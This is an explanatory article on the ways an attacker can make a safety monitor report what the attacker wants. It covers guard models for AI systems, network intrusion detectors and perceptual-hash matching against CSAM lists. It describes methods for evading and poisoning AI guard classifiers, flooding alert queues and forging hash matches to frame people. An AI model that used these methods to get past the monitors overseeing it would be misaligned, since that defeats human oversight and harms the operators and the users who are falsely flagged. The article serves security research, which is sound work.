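# From evading a safety monitor to fully controlling what it reports

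## What a monitor reports and how much of it an attacker can choose

A safety monitor is a classifier that reads a system's inputs, outputs or internal states and reports whether something is wrong. Examples include spam filters, network intrusion detectors, malware scanners, and guard models, which label requests to an AI system or its replies as safe or unsafe. Another part of the system then acts on the report by letting the item through, blocking it, or queuing it for human review.

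Much of what a monitor reads comes from people with a stake in what it reports. A spammer, for example, writes the email that the spam filter judges. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on this problem to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a simple filter and leave it readable. Most later work has also studied how attackers get something harmful past a monitor. But an attacker may instead want the monitor to flag something harmless, or to give one particular wrong answer out of several, or to give whatever answer the attacker chooses. A monitor that withstands one of these attacks can still be vulnerable to another.

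### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Most monitors first compute a score $s(x)$ for each item $x$, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. The operator sets a threshold $\tau$, and the monitor flags $x$ when $s(x) \geq \tau$. The report is the resulting decision to flag $x$ or not.

A monitor that combines several scores and thresholds can produce more than two reports. JEV, sold by TypeSafe AI, is a decision model, which picks one answer from a fixed list and gives a probability for each option. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, tested it with the moderation policy that TypeSafe recommends, which has four possible reports: pass, review, block or support. JEV answers four yes/no questions about a message, such as whether it is a jailbreak (an attempt to get an AI system to break its rules), and rates how severe the harm would be. If the probability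 for any question reaches 0.35, the policy sends the message to review. If it reaches 0.70, the policy blocks the message, or sends it to a support path if the question concerned self-harm. A severity of 2 or more turns a review into a block. All other messages pass.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the usual definitions for a monitor with two reports. A false positive is a harmless item that the monitor classifies as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful item that it classifies as harmless. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags. These definitions also work for a monitor with four reports if any report other than "pass" counts as a flag, which is how Li and colleagues count. In their test, JEV flagged 79 of 100 harmful requests and 27 of 100 harmless ones, so its false negative rate was 21% and its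 false positive rate was 27%. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose language model that they prompted with the same questions, flagged 81 of the harmful requests and 9 of the harmless ones. The harmless requests came from a set that pairs them with harmful ones to make the task hard, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false positives.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rapid Poison* that an operator whose classifier produces too many false alarms may have to raise the threshold and so catch fewer real attacks. An attacker who can directly cause only false alarms may therefore indirectly cause some misses too.

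The false positive rate is measured on items that nobody has tampered with, so it is a poor guide to how easily an attacker can cause an alarm on purpose, and the reverse also holds. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered harmless images so that guard models flagged them. The guards flagged between 0 and 0.4% of the images before the alteration, but *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) explains that Shi and colleagues had kept only images that a guard already passed, and had replaced any prompt that set off an alarm on a clean image. This selection is a sensible way to measure an attack, because it excludes alarms that would have gone off anyway, but it leaves the ordinary false positive rate unknown.

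Some monitors also give different answers to the same item. When Li and colleagues repeated identical requests, JEV's report changed in 1.0% of moderation cases, while the general-purpose language models' reports changed in 4.0 to 8.6%. A 5% attack success rate is therefore evidence that the attack had an effect on JEV, but could be due to chance for some of the other models.

### The reachable set

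Let $Y$ be the list of reports that a monitor $f$ can give. For an item $x$, let $E(x)$ be the set of versions of $x$ that the attacker is able to submit, including $x$ itself. The reachable set contains every report that the attacker can obtain on that item:

$$R(x) = \{\, f(x') : x' \in E(x) \,\}$$

How much of a monitor's report an attacker can choose depends heavily on $E(x)$. Research on images usually allows only "small" changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) writes this as $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $\mathcal{D}$ measures the distance between the two versions; one common form forbids changing any pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The paper notes that the size of the change may not matter for malware, as long as the altered program still does its damage. An attacker might meet that condition by adding code that never runs.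 *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests decision models by letting the attacker append text to one field of a record and change nothing else.

Whatever the limit, the changes must leave the correct report as it was. If a malware author deletes the malicious code and the scanner then passes the file, the scanner is right. Write $g(x)$ for the correct report, which is the same for every version in $E(x)$. The degrees of power are then:

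- Forced miss: $x$ is harmful, the monitor flags it unaltered, and $R(x)$ contains the report "harmless".
- Forced alarm: $x$ is harmless, the monitor passes it unaltered, and $R(x)$ contains a report of harm.
- Chosen output: $R(x)$ contains $t$, one specific wrong report that the attacker picked in advance.
- Full control: $R(x) = Y$, so the attacker can obtain every report the monitor is able to give.

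Birur and colleagues also measure a quantity between the last two, the fraction of wrong answers that an attacker can reach on an item. With $|Y|$ possible reports, this fraction is $|R(x) \setminus \{g(x)\}| \, / \, (|Y| - 1)$. They attack each wrong answer separately and count only items that the model answered correctly before the attack. Full control in this sense requires a separate altered version of the item for each wrong answer, and the attacker submits the version that produces the report they want.

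An attacker who can usually produce a chosen output may still be unable to produce every output from the same input, so full control needs to be measured separately. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack that altered images of handwritten digits so that a neural network classified them as another digit of the attacker's choice. The attack succeeded 97.10% of the time and changed about 4% of the input features on average. Each image has nine wrong answers. If failures were independent, all nine attacks would succeed on only about 77% of images ($0.971^9$). Failures probably cluster on the harder images, which would raise this figure.

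Experiments like these usually find only part of $R(x)$. If an altered item makes the monitor return $t$, then $t$ is reachable (setting aside monitors that answer at random), but a failed search proves very little. Carlini and colleagues explain that the worst case over all allowed changes is computable in principle but usually intractable in practice. A measured attack success rate is therefore best read as a lower bound for the items tested, because a better search over the same $E(x)$ can only add to it.

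### Why the degrees do not form a ladder

These powers can't be ranked so that each one includes those below it. For example, a malware scanner might have two possible reports, "alarm" and "pass", and two items to scan, a malicious program and an ordinary one. Four such scanners could respond to the same attacker as follows.

| Scanner | Reachable on the malicious program | Reachable on the ordinary program | What the attacker can force |
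|---|---|---|---|
| A | alarm | pass | nothing |
| B | alarm | pass, alarm | alarms only |
| C | alarm, pass | pass | misses only |
| D | alarm, pass | pass, alarm | both errors |

Scanners B and C are easy to build if the attacker can add material to a file but cannot remove any. A scanner that raises an alarm whenever a file contains a blacklisted string behaves like B. The attacker can cause a false alarm by pasting a listed string into an innocent file, but cannot hide a listed string that is already there. A scanner that passes every file containing an approved marker, and classifies all other files correctly, behaves like C. The attacker can force a miss by copying the marker into malware, but nothing added to an innocent file will trigger an alarm. An attacker who can force false alarms therefore cannot necessarily force misses, and vice versa.

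The table also shows that when a monitor answers only yes or no, each item has just one wrong answer, so an attacker who can force that answer fully controls the output for that item. On the malicious program, scanner C therefore gives the attacker a forced miss, a chosen output and full control of the item. But the attacker does not control scanner C as a whole, because it cannot be made to flag an innocent file. Controlling a whole yes/no monitor requires the ability to flip its answers on both harmful and harmless items, which only scanner D allows.

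When a monitor has more possible answers, a single item can distinguish the degrees of control. For example, three hypothetical monitors might judge the same harmful request under JEV's four-report policy, where the correct report is "block".

| Monitor | Reachable reports | Wrong answers reachable | Forced miss? | Full control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | block, pass | 1 of 3 | yes | no |
| Q | block, review, support | 2 of 3 | no | no |
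| S | block, pass, review, support | 3 of 3 | yes | yes |

With a harmful request, the attacker has more choice against monitor Q than against monitor P but can do less harm, because a request that goes to review or support never gets through unseen. With a harmless request, "block" hurts the person who sent it, while "review" takes up a reviewer's time, so an attacker who can only reach "block" cannot fill up the review queue. The number of answers an attacker can reach is a poor guide to damage unless one also knows what the operator does with each answer.

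The length of the answer list also matters when comparing studies. Birur and colleagues observe that full control of a record takes one successful attack when there are two possible answers and eight when there are nine. Their overall rates combine both kinds of record and range from about a fifth of records on the most resistant model to nearly all on the weakest.

Real monitors show this sort of lopsidedness. Li and colleagues added a sentence to phishing emails claiming that the email was a training example. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, then missed 62% of the phishing it had previously flagged. The same claim made Prompt Guard 2, a smaller Meta classifier that looks for instructions planted in text, flag more of the emails. Two forged additions to JEV's input let no harmful requests through and raised its estimate that the message was a jailbreak by 0.15 and 0.10. Li and colleagues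 measured those increases on harmful requests, so the results only hint that the same additions might force alarms on harmless ones.

### How many items, which route, and what the attacker knows

The definitions so far cover one item at a time and assume the monitor stays fixed. Attacks with the same degree of power can still differ on three further questions.

Attacks differ in how many items they have to cover. A fraudster may need a single email to get through, while a vandal may want every email blocked. Barreno and colleagues call these extremes targeted and indiscriminate and treat them as the ends of a spectrum. Many useful attacks fall between them. For example, Huang and colleagues made a classifier flag harmless queries in one file format, on one academic subject or about one named company, and leave most others alone. Attacks also differ in whether each item needs its own alteration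 or one alteration works for many. Birur and colleagues searched for new text for every record and every wrong answer. In Shi and colleagues' scenario, other people download the altered image and submit it with their own questions, so the alteration has to work with text the attacker has never seen.

Attackers can also change $f$ itself, because operators often retrain monitors on recent data and attackers supply some of that data. The monitor can then give a wrong report on an item that nobody has altered. Huang and colleagues attacked a defence named Rapid Response, which takes newly discovered jailbreaks, has a language model write variants of them, and retrains a classifier on the result. They planted 18 examples, enough to corrupt about 1% of a training set of 6,000. Depending on the attack, the retrained classifier flagged up to 100% of the harmless queries they targeted, or missed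 up to 96% of harmful queries containing a trigger they chose.

Surprisingly, the attackers could cause misses as well as false alarms, even though they could only influence examples that the system would label unsafe, which would be expected to make a classifier more suspicious. They took ordinary texts about a subject, such as Harry Potter, removed every mention of it, and got what was left into the training set as unsafe examples. The classifier then saw the subject only in safe texts and, as Huang and colleagues interpret the result, learned to treat it as a sign of safety.

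Finally, the attacker's knowledge determines how much of the reachable set they can find. It does not change the set itself, which depends only on $f$ and $E(x)$. Papernot and colleagues distinguish five levels of knowledge. From strongest to weakest, the attacker has the network and its training data, the network with its learned parameters, similar training data, the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs, or only some past input-output pairs. Li and colleagues use three levels that are closer to commercial practice. The attacker may see only the final decision, also know the questions because the vendor has published them, or buy access to the same model and experiment in private.

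An attacker who can query a model may need to know little else about it. Birur and colleagues worked only from the answers and probabilities that each model returned, and their successful attacks took a median of 17 to 72 queries, depending on the model. Shi and colleagues' attack, by contrast, depended almost entirely on knowing the particular model, since images built with full access to one guard fooled the other guards less than 4% of the time. Carlini and colleagues recommend that defenders assume the attacker knows how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, under which only a small, replaceable secret such as a key needs to stay hidden. Biggio and Roli add that even "zero-knowledge" attackers usually know what task the monitor performs and roughly which features of the input it uses, because otherwise they could not choose sensible changes to try.

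### How the standard taxonomies divide these attacks

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues introduced the most influential classification of attacks in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* and completed it in a 2010 article. It has three axes: whether an attack influences training (causative) or not (exploratory), whether it is targeted or indiscriminate, and whether it violates integrity or availability. In their account, an integrity attack gets harmful items in through false negatives, while an availability attack keeps harmless items out, usually through false positives. Their example of an availability attack is a merchant who wants an intrusion detector to block a competitor's customers.

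This fits forced misses and forced alarms well. It doesn't cover chosen outputs, because Barreno and colleagues considered only two classes and left the rest to future work, even though the spam filter in their experiments had a third label, "unsure". They also remarked that exploratory availability attacks on learning systems were "not common", and guessed that anyone who wanted to disrupt a service without touching its training had easier ways to do it. That remark is now out of date, since attacks like that of Shi and colleagues are of this type.

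Papernot and colleagues worked in image recognition, where there are many classes and none of them means "harmful". They list four goals: lowering the classifier's confidence, causing any wrong answer, producing some input that gets a particular answer, and turning a given input into a particular wrong answer. "Chosen output" here means the last of these. They count all four as integrity violations, so a forced alarm is an integrity attack in their scheme, though it is an availability attack in the other.

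The word "targeted" also changes meaning. Barreno and colleagues use it to describe which items the attacker cares about, while Papernot and colleagues use it to describe which wrong answer the attacker wants. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced the term "error specificity" for the choice of answer. Biggio and Roli distinguish it from "attack specificity", the choice of items, and warn of the confusion in a footnote.

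*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current reference document of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by whether they break availability, integrity or privacy. Availability now means other people's timely and reliable access to the service. For classifiers, the availability attacks it lists are corrupted training data, corrupted models, and inputs that waste time and energy. It calls altering an item to change the prediction "evasion" and puts it under integrity, whichever way the prediction changes. Many other writers use "evasion" only for forced misses. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also puts altered inputs under integrity and denial of service under availability. A forced alarm has features of both categories, because the method is evasion but a user whose harmless request the system refuses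 loses access.

Li and colleagues define their four goals by what the operator's policy does with the item, which comes closest to the degrees of power above. Evasion (G1) moves a harmful item from "block" to "pass". Targeted misrouting (G2) produces the action the attacker chose. Availability (G4) pushes harmless traffic into review; Li and colleagues probed this goal without pursuing it. Confident escape (G3) moves a harmful item toward "pass" while the monitor still reports a confidence of at least 0.7. This goal matters when the operator sends low-confidence decisions to a human reviewer. "Pass, confident" and "pass, unsure" are then different reports in the notation used here, because they lead to different actions. In one of their tests, an added sentence softened JEV's report on 19 of 79 flagged requests and moved 7 of them to "pass". All 7 had low confidence, so an operator with that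 rule would have sent them to a reviewer.

| Degree of power | Barreno and colleagues | Papernot and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced miss | integrity | misclassification (integrity) | integrity | G1, evasion |
| Forced alarm | availability | misclassification (integrity) | integrity by method, availability by effect | G4, availability |
| Chosen output | no separate class | source/target misclassification | integrity | G2, targeted misrouting |
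| Full control | no separate class | no separate class | no separate class | no separate class |

Researchers neglected forced alarms partly by choice. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that for defenders against malware, a harmless program classified as malware "may be uninteresting". That is reasonable if a false alarm only annoys one user, but less so if an attacker uses the monitor's errors in one of three ways that the standard categories do not single out. Alarm flooding means forcing so many alarms that reviewers or machines cannot deal with the real ones. Framing means making the monitor report another person's harmless item as a violation. Covert signalling means using the monitor's reports to carry a message that its operator did not intend.

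## Flooding intrusion detectors with false alarms

The earliest well-documented case of alarm flooding comes from network intrusion detection between 1998 and 2001. A network intrusion detector reads copies of the packets (small units of data) that cross a network and raises an alert when some of them look like an attack. Analysts then read the alerts, now usually in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems. Several people independently found that they could make a detector raise almost any alert they chose, hundreds of times a second, by sending packets that were harmless to the machines receiving them.

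### Published rules

Snort, a free intrusion detector, compares each packet with a list of rules. A rule names a protocol, the addresses and ports involved (a port is a number that identifies a service on a machine), and often some flags or a string of bytes that the packet must contain. If a packet meets all the conditions, Snort raises the alert written into the rule. In *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, Patton, Yurcik and Doss examine a rule for detecting Netbus, a program that gives an intruder remote control of a computer. The rule matches any packet that leaves a certain port on a machine inside the organisation and carries the flags a server uses to accept a connection.

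A packet can meet those conditions without having anything to do with Netbus. The Snort project published its rules, so anyone could read a rule and build a packet that matched it. Such a packet does no damage, so the alert it triggers is a forced alarm. The alert is also a chosen output, because each rule has its own alert and the attacker decides which rule to match.

People wrote these rules by hand, which makes Snort much easier to trigger than a monitor that learned from data. An attacker can read the conditions, meet them, and know in advance which alert will follow. A learned monitor has no such list, so the attacker must search for an input that it flags, and that input may work on only one model, as Shi and colleagues found with AI guard models. But analysts run out of time with either kind of monitor, so the arithmetic of review queues applies to learned monitors too, as do the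 weaknesses of rate limits, grouping and ranking.

### Four commercial detectors in 1998

In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) tested RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and NFR, a general monitoring engine that could serve as an intrusion detector. They started from the fact that a detector receives copies of packets but cannot observe what the destination computer does with them. If the detector discards a packet that the destination accepts, an attacker can hide part of an attack in it, which they called evasion. If the detector accepts a packet that the destination discards, an attacker can add junk that breaks up the pattern the detector is looking for, which they called insertion. Both techniques force the detector to miss attacks.

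They sent one well-known attack on web servers in 27 ways, though they could not run every test on every product. All four products missed the attack whenever they split it into IP fragments, pieces of a packet that the destination puts back together.

In some of the tests, a correct detector would have raised no alarm, because the destination would never have processed the attack. Ptacek and Newsham were mainly looking for insertion, but these tests also showed whether an attacker could force false alarms. In one, they sent the attack without first opening a connection. Of the four detectors, only RealSecure and NFR reported an attack. Those two also raised alarms over packets with invalid IP checksums, which most computers discard. SessionWall was the strictest of the four and raised no alarm in either test, but it lost track of a real attack when fake requests to open a connection arrived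 in the middle of it.

Ptacek and Newsham also described how to exhaust a detector's processor, memory, disk or network link. These attacks matter more against a detector than against a firewall, because a good firewall blocks all traffic when it crashes, while traffic past a crashed detector continues unmonitored.

### Alarms on demand in 2001

Coretez Giovanni wrote Stick, a tool that read Snort's rules and sent packets that matched them, in random order and from forged addresses. Giovanni's *Fun with Packets* describes the target as "the human processes that support intrusion detection". Organisations hire just enough people to handle the usual number of alarms, so a large number of false ones leaves nobody free to look for the real attack.

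He reported the results of his own tests on a security mailing list, posting as Cortez (Cortez (2001), *Re: Stick DOS*). Stick produced about 250 alarms a second. Snort running on Linux hit 100% processor use and began dropping packets, so it could no longer inspect all of the traffic. In repeated trials, RealSecure stopped working two seconds into the attack. Some other products were unaffected. He held back the tool to give vendors time to change their products, but the FBI had already issued a warning about it. Tedesco and Aickelin quote the phrase "essentially disarms intrusion detection systems" from that episode in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*.

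They list three harms from a flood:

- The detector's storage fills up, so it can't log anything further.
- The detector exceeds the rate at which it can issue alerts, and loses some of them or stops working.
- The analyst can't tell the real attacks from the false ones.

Better hardware helps with storage and throughput but does little to help the analyst. Tedesco and Aickelin point out that hiring ten times as many analysts would be extremely expensive and might not make the work ten times faster.

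Patton and colleagues built a similar tool at about the same time and kept it private. It triggered almost all the rules in Snort 1.6.3, several hundred different alarms in all, one after another or all at once. They thought a competent administrator would recognise a Stick attack, and worried more about false alarms that nobody would recognise as false. An attacker could use these to make an innocent party look like the source of an attack, or to discredit the detector's logs as evidence. An attacker could also repeat harmless activity until the administrator decides to ignore it, then carry out a real attack that looks the same. The experiment showed only that the tool could trigger the alarms. No analysts took part, so these uses rest on reasonable predictions about how people would react.

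Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer gave more exact figures in *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing* (2003). Snort 1.8.6 came with 1,243 rules, and their tool triggered the intended alert for 949 of them in each of 100 runs. Snot, an earlier public tool written for a slightly older version of Snort, triggered the intended alerts for 528 of 1,212 rules.

They then sent the same traffic to Net Prowler, a commercial detector whose rules they could not see. On average it raised alerts for only 101.5 of the 949 forgeries, but it also missed five of the seven real attacks or probes they launched. It probably raised no alert for most of the forgeries because it didn't check for the attacks they imitated. A low rate of forced alarms is therefore weak evidence of a good design unless the monitor also detects real attacks.

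### The base-rate argument

False alarms were a problem even without an attacker. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to the question of how many alarms are real. With $I$ for an intrusion and $A$ for an alarm:

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

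Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, which affect 20 records in total. If the detector flags all 20 and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it also flags about 10 harmless records, so two thirds of its alarms are real. If the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, it flags about 1,000 harmless records and only 2% of its alarms are real. The detection rate matters much less. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% only reduces the share of real alarms from 67% to 58%.

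Axelsson's inputs were assumptions, but measurements are consistent with the conclusion. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one large operations centre in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

An attacker can make this worse by forcing false alarms that tuning the detector cannot fix. Let $T$ be the number of true alarms, $B$ the number of ordinary false alarms and $F$ the number of forced ones. The share of alarms that are real is $T/(T+B+F)$. The operator can reduce $B$ by writing better rules or raising a threshold, but $F$ depends on how much the attacker sends. A proven limit on the false positive rate does not limit $F$ if the proof covers only untampered items.

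### A flooded review queue

Suppose a team receives 200 alerts a day, 10 of them real, and has just enough time to read them all. An attacker then raises the total to 10,000. If the team can't tell the alerts apart and reads 200 at random, the expected number of real ones it finds is

$$200 \times \frac{10}{10{,}000} = 0.2$$

The team used to find ten real alerts a day and now finds about one every five days. On any given day, it has roughly an 82% chance of finding none. At its reported speed, Stick would produce the 9,800 extra alerts in about 39 seconds.

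This calculation favors the attacker, because some forgeries are easy to spot. But even if the team could instantly discard 95% of them, 690 alerts would remain, including the real ones, and reading 200 of those would turn up only about 3 of the 10. A more serious limitation is that a flood is obvious. The operator learns that someone is interfering, can call in more people, and can search the stored alerts later. Flooding therefore suits an attacker who needs to stay hidden for hours better than one who needs to stay hidden for months.

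It is hard to say exactly how much spare capacity real teams have. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) notes that there is no standard benchmark for alert volume. It cites a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organisation, and other reports of well over 10,000. Fuchs (2026) puts the figure for enterprises at more than 3,000 in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a paper for the SANS Institute, which does security training and research. Fuchs adds that two thirds of teams cannot keep pace, and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. The two-thirds figure needs some caution because Fuchs credits it to the institute's 2025 survey, but the published survey report does not include it.

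That report, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), does give a typical team size of about ten full-time staff. In the *SherAgent* (2026) user study, analysts took 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. At that pace, 200 alerts take 33 to 67 hours. Ten people working eight hours each have 80 hours between them, if they all come in and do nothing else. A team like this would be close to its limit before any attack, and 10,000 alerts would take at least 1,600 hours.

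AI tools might read many more alerts than people can. Crowley (2026) found in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning tools, though only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. But an AI reviewer is also a monitor that reads material supplied by attackers. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI alert screening and found persistent gaps in research on robustness to attack.

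### Defences and how attackers can use them

The most direct defence against Stick was to check that a connection existed. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, requires two computers to exchange three messages before they send data, and Stick skipped this step. Snort 1.8 added an option to ignore TCP packets outside an established connection, and Mutz and colleagues measured its effect on their own forgeries.

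| Protocol | Rules in Snort 1.8.6 | Triggered, check off | Triggered, check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 948 | 739 | 0 |
| UDP | 136 | 130 | 130 |
| ICMP | 128 | 80 | 80 |
| IP | 31 | 0 | 0 |

The check stopped every forged TCP alarm but no UDP or ICMP alarms, because those protocols have no connections to check. The remaining 210 alarms are enough for a flood. With more effort, an attacker can open real connections if some machine on the network will answer. The check can also let an attacker force the detector to miss an attack, because the detector has to remember every open connection. Ptacek and Newsham describe how an attacker could open so many meaningless connections that the detector discards its records of older ones, including the one carrying the real attack.

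Rate limits work regardless of protocol. Tedesco and Aickelin used a token bucket, which gains tokens at a fixed rate up to a maximum. Each alert uses one token, and the detector drops any alert that arrives when the bucket is empty. When they replayed a recorded 80-second flood with a limit of one alert a second and a bucket of ten tokens, the number of alerts fell from 300,299 to 109. But the bucket drops real alerts as well as forged ones. If a real attack had triggered the same filter at a random moment in that flood, its alert would have had about a 1 in 2,800 chance of getting through. An attacker who has read the rules knows which alert the real attack will cause, and can flood the detector with alerts of that kind.

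Grouping avoids throwing alerts away. The detector keeps one alert and a count, so the analyst sees that alert A occurred 300,000 times. Tedesco and Aickelin calculate that this would shrink the log of the same flood from 472 megabytes to under one, even with the time of every alert preserved. Grouping works best when the alerts are identical, but tools like Stick vary the source address. The operator then has to decide which differences to ignore, and a real alert that differs from the forged ones only in those ways is counted as another repeat. If the full data is kept on disk, an investigator can find the real alert later, but probably not in time to stop the attack.

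In *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Tedesco and Aickelin (2008) tried to keep the important alerts with an attack graph, a map of the steps by which an intruder could exploit known weaknesses in a particular network. Each step has its own token bucket, so a flood of alerts about one step cannot crowd out alerts about another. In their test this reduced 300,741 alerts to 696. Alerts about an attack on a weakness missing from the map get no such protection, and an attacker who floods the same step they are using may still hide the true source among forged ones. In both studies Tedesco and Aickelin measured the volume of alerts and the running time, but did not plant a real attack in the flood to see whether its alert survived.

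Ranking lets analysts read the most severe alerts first. But an attacker who chooses which rule to trigger also chooses the alert's severity, and can forge severe alerts until the top of the list is as crowded as the whole queue was. The attacker can also make the real attack look minor. Snort 1.8.6 stopped at the first rule that a packet matched. Mutz and colleagues took a working exploit that gave an intruder full control of a machine and altered it to also match a rule for a less serious problem. The exploit still worked, and with the rules in a certain order, Snort reported only the lesser problem. Snort 2.0 changed how it chose between matching rules, but they expected a similar trick to remain possible in principle. An operator who reads only severe alerts would miss such an attack, even though the detector raised an alarm.

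Analysts under pressure also write rules to suppress whole categories of familiar alerts, and Ndichu and colleagues warn that sophisticated attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. Software that learns what is normal can also start to discount familiar activity. Giovanni recalls a detector from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory whose operators stopped trusting its statistical scores once an intrusion had begun, because the longer an attack went on, the more normal it appeared.

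The remaining option is to have the detector block suspicious addresses automatically, without a person involved. Ptacek and Newsham warned that an attacker could then forge attacks that seem to come from an organisation's DNS servers, which translate names into network addresses, and the detector would cut off its own network's access to them. They suggested a list of addresses that the detector must never block, though none of the products they tested appeared to support one. They also noted that an attacker who can forge traffic from an address on the list can attack without being blocked.

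## Making innocent images match a list of illegal ones

A false network alert mostly wastes an analyst's time, but a false report that someone has child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can make that person lose their accounts and reputation. Many online services look for CSAM by comparing uploaded images with a list of known illegal ones. The list holds perceptual hashes, short codes that are the same or nearly the same for images that look alike, so a service can search for an image without keeping a copy of it. Researchers have shown that they can alter a harmless image until its hash matches one on such a list.

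### Three hashes and Apple's plan

An ordinary cryptographic hash also turns a file into a short code, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, so a search based on it would miss any copy that someone had resized or compressed. A perceptual hash has to produce the same code, or a similar one, after edits like these.

In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) describe the two most widely deployed perceptual hashes. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College invented in 2009, shrinks an image to 26 by 26 pixels, converts it to grey and covers it with 36 overlapping squares. For each square it computes four sums that describe the edges in it, which gives 144 numbers in all. PDQ, which Facebook published in 2019, shrinks the image to 64 by 64 pixels, breaks it into 256 coarse and fine patterns, and uses one bit per pattern to record whether it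 is stronger than the median.

Both hashes allow near matches. If $H(x)$ is the code of an image $x$, $D$ is a code on the list and $d$ measures the distance between codes, the image matches when

$$d(H(x), D) \leq \Delta$$

A larger $\Delta$ catches more edited copies and also causes more false matches. Microsoft has not disclosed the distance or the threshold it uses.

NeuralHash, which Apple announced in August 2021, uses a neural network to compute an image's hash. According to *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021), the network turns the image into 128 numbers, and a fixed matrix turns those into 96. Each bit of the 96-bit hash records whether one of these 96 numbers is positive or negative.

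Apple planned to run NeuralHash on people's own devices, which is called client-side scanning. A phone would compute the code of each photo being uploaded to iCloud and compare it with an encrypted list from child-protection organisations, including the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Apple would learn nothing until an account reached a set number of matches, initially 30, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). Apple could then decrypt small copies of the matching photos, and its staff would review them before reporting anyone.

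A hash that runs on everyone's device is hard to keep secret. Within two weeks of the announcement, a pseudonymous developer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software. Hours later someone else produced two different images with the same hash, as the web roundup *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) records. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one.

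### Evasion, collisions and targeted matches

News coverage tended to run together three attacks that give an attacker very different powers:

- Evasion alters a listed image so that its code no longer matches. This is a forced miss.
- A collision is any pair of unlike images with matching codes. The attacker does not care what the code is.
- A targeted match alters a harmless image until its code matches one that is already on the list. This is a forced alarm.

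To frame a chosen person, an attacker needs a targeted match, which is an innocent image that the scanner matches to one on the list. Evasion only hides images from the scanner. A collision between two holiday photos has no effect if neither is on the list, because the scanner never compares users' photos with each other.

Evasion and targeted matches exploit opposite properties of a hash, as Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* points out. Evasion is easy when small edits change the code a lot, and forging a match is easy when an attacker can steer the code towards a chosen value. We can therefore infer little about one from evidence about the other. Struppek and colleagues changed the NeuralHash code of all 10,000 images they tried, even when they required half the bits to flip. But Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual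 Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, found PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash all fairly robust. Their result gives no reassurance about framing, because they studied evasion and attempts to reconstruct an image from its code.

### Forging a match with a listed image

Struppek and colleagues could not use a real CSAM list, so they built a stand-in from the codes of 20,580 dog photos. They took 10,000 unrelated images from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and adjusted the pixels of each one step by step. Each step moved the image's code towards one on the list while trying to limit visible changes to the picture. All 96 bits of the code matched for 90.81% of the images, after an average of 1,190 steps. Most of the altered images had patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

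The target for each image was the listed code already closest to its own. The experiment therefore measured how often an attacker can force an alarm by matching some entry on a long list, not whether they can match a specific entry they choose. An attacker trying to frame someone can use any entry, but one who knew only a few listed codes would have fewer nearby targets and might succeed less often.

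PhotoDNA and PDQ are harder to attack this way because an attacker cannot easily calculate from their designs which pixel changes will help. Prokos and colleagues estimated the helpful changes by trial. They added small random changes to an image, measured how each one affected the distance to the target code, and moved the image in the direction that the better changes had in common. The attacker must be able to run the hash and must have the target code, but does not need to know how the hash works or to have seen the illegal image.

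To choose thresholds, they measured the distances between 157 dissimilar photos. The closest pair was 1,809 apart under PhotoDNA and 92 apart under PDQ, so they counted anything within 1,800 under PhotoDNA or 90 under PDQ as a match. The sample is small for setting thresholds, and a real service might use stricter ones.

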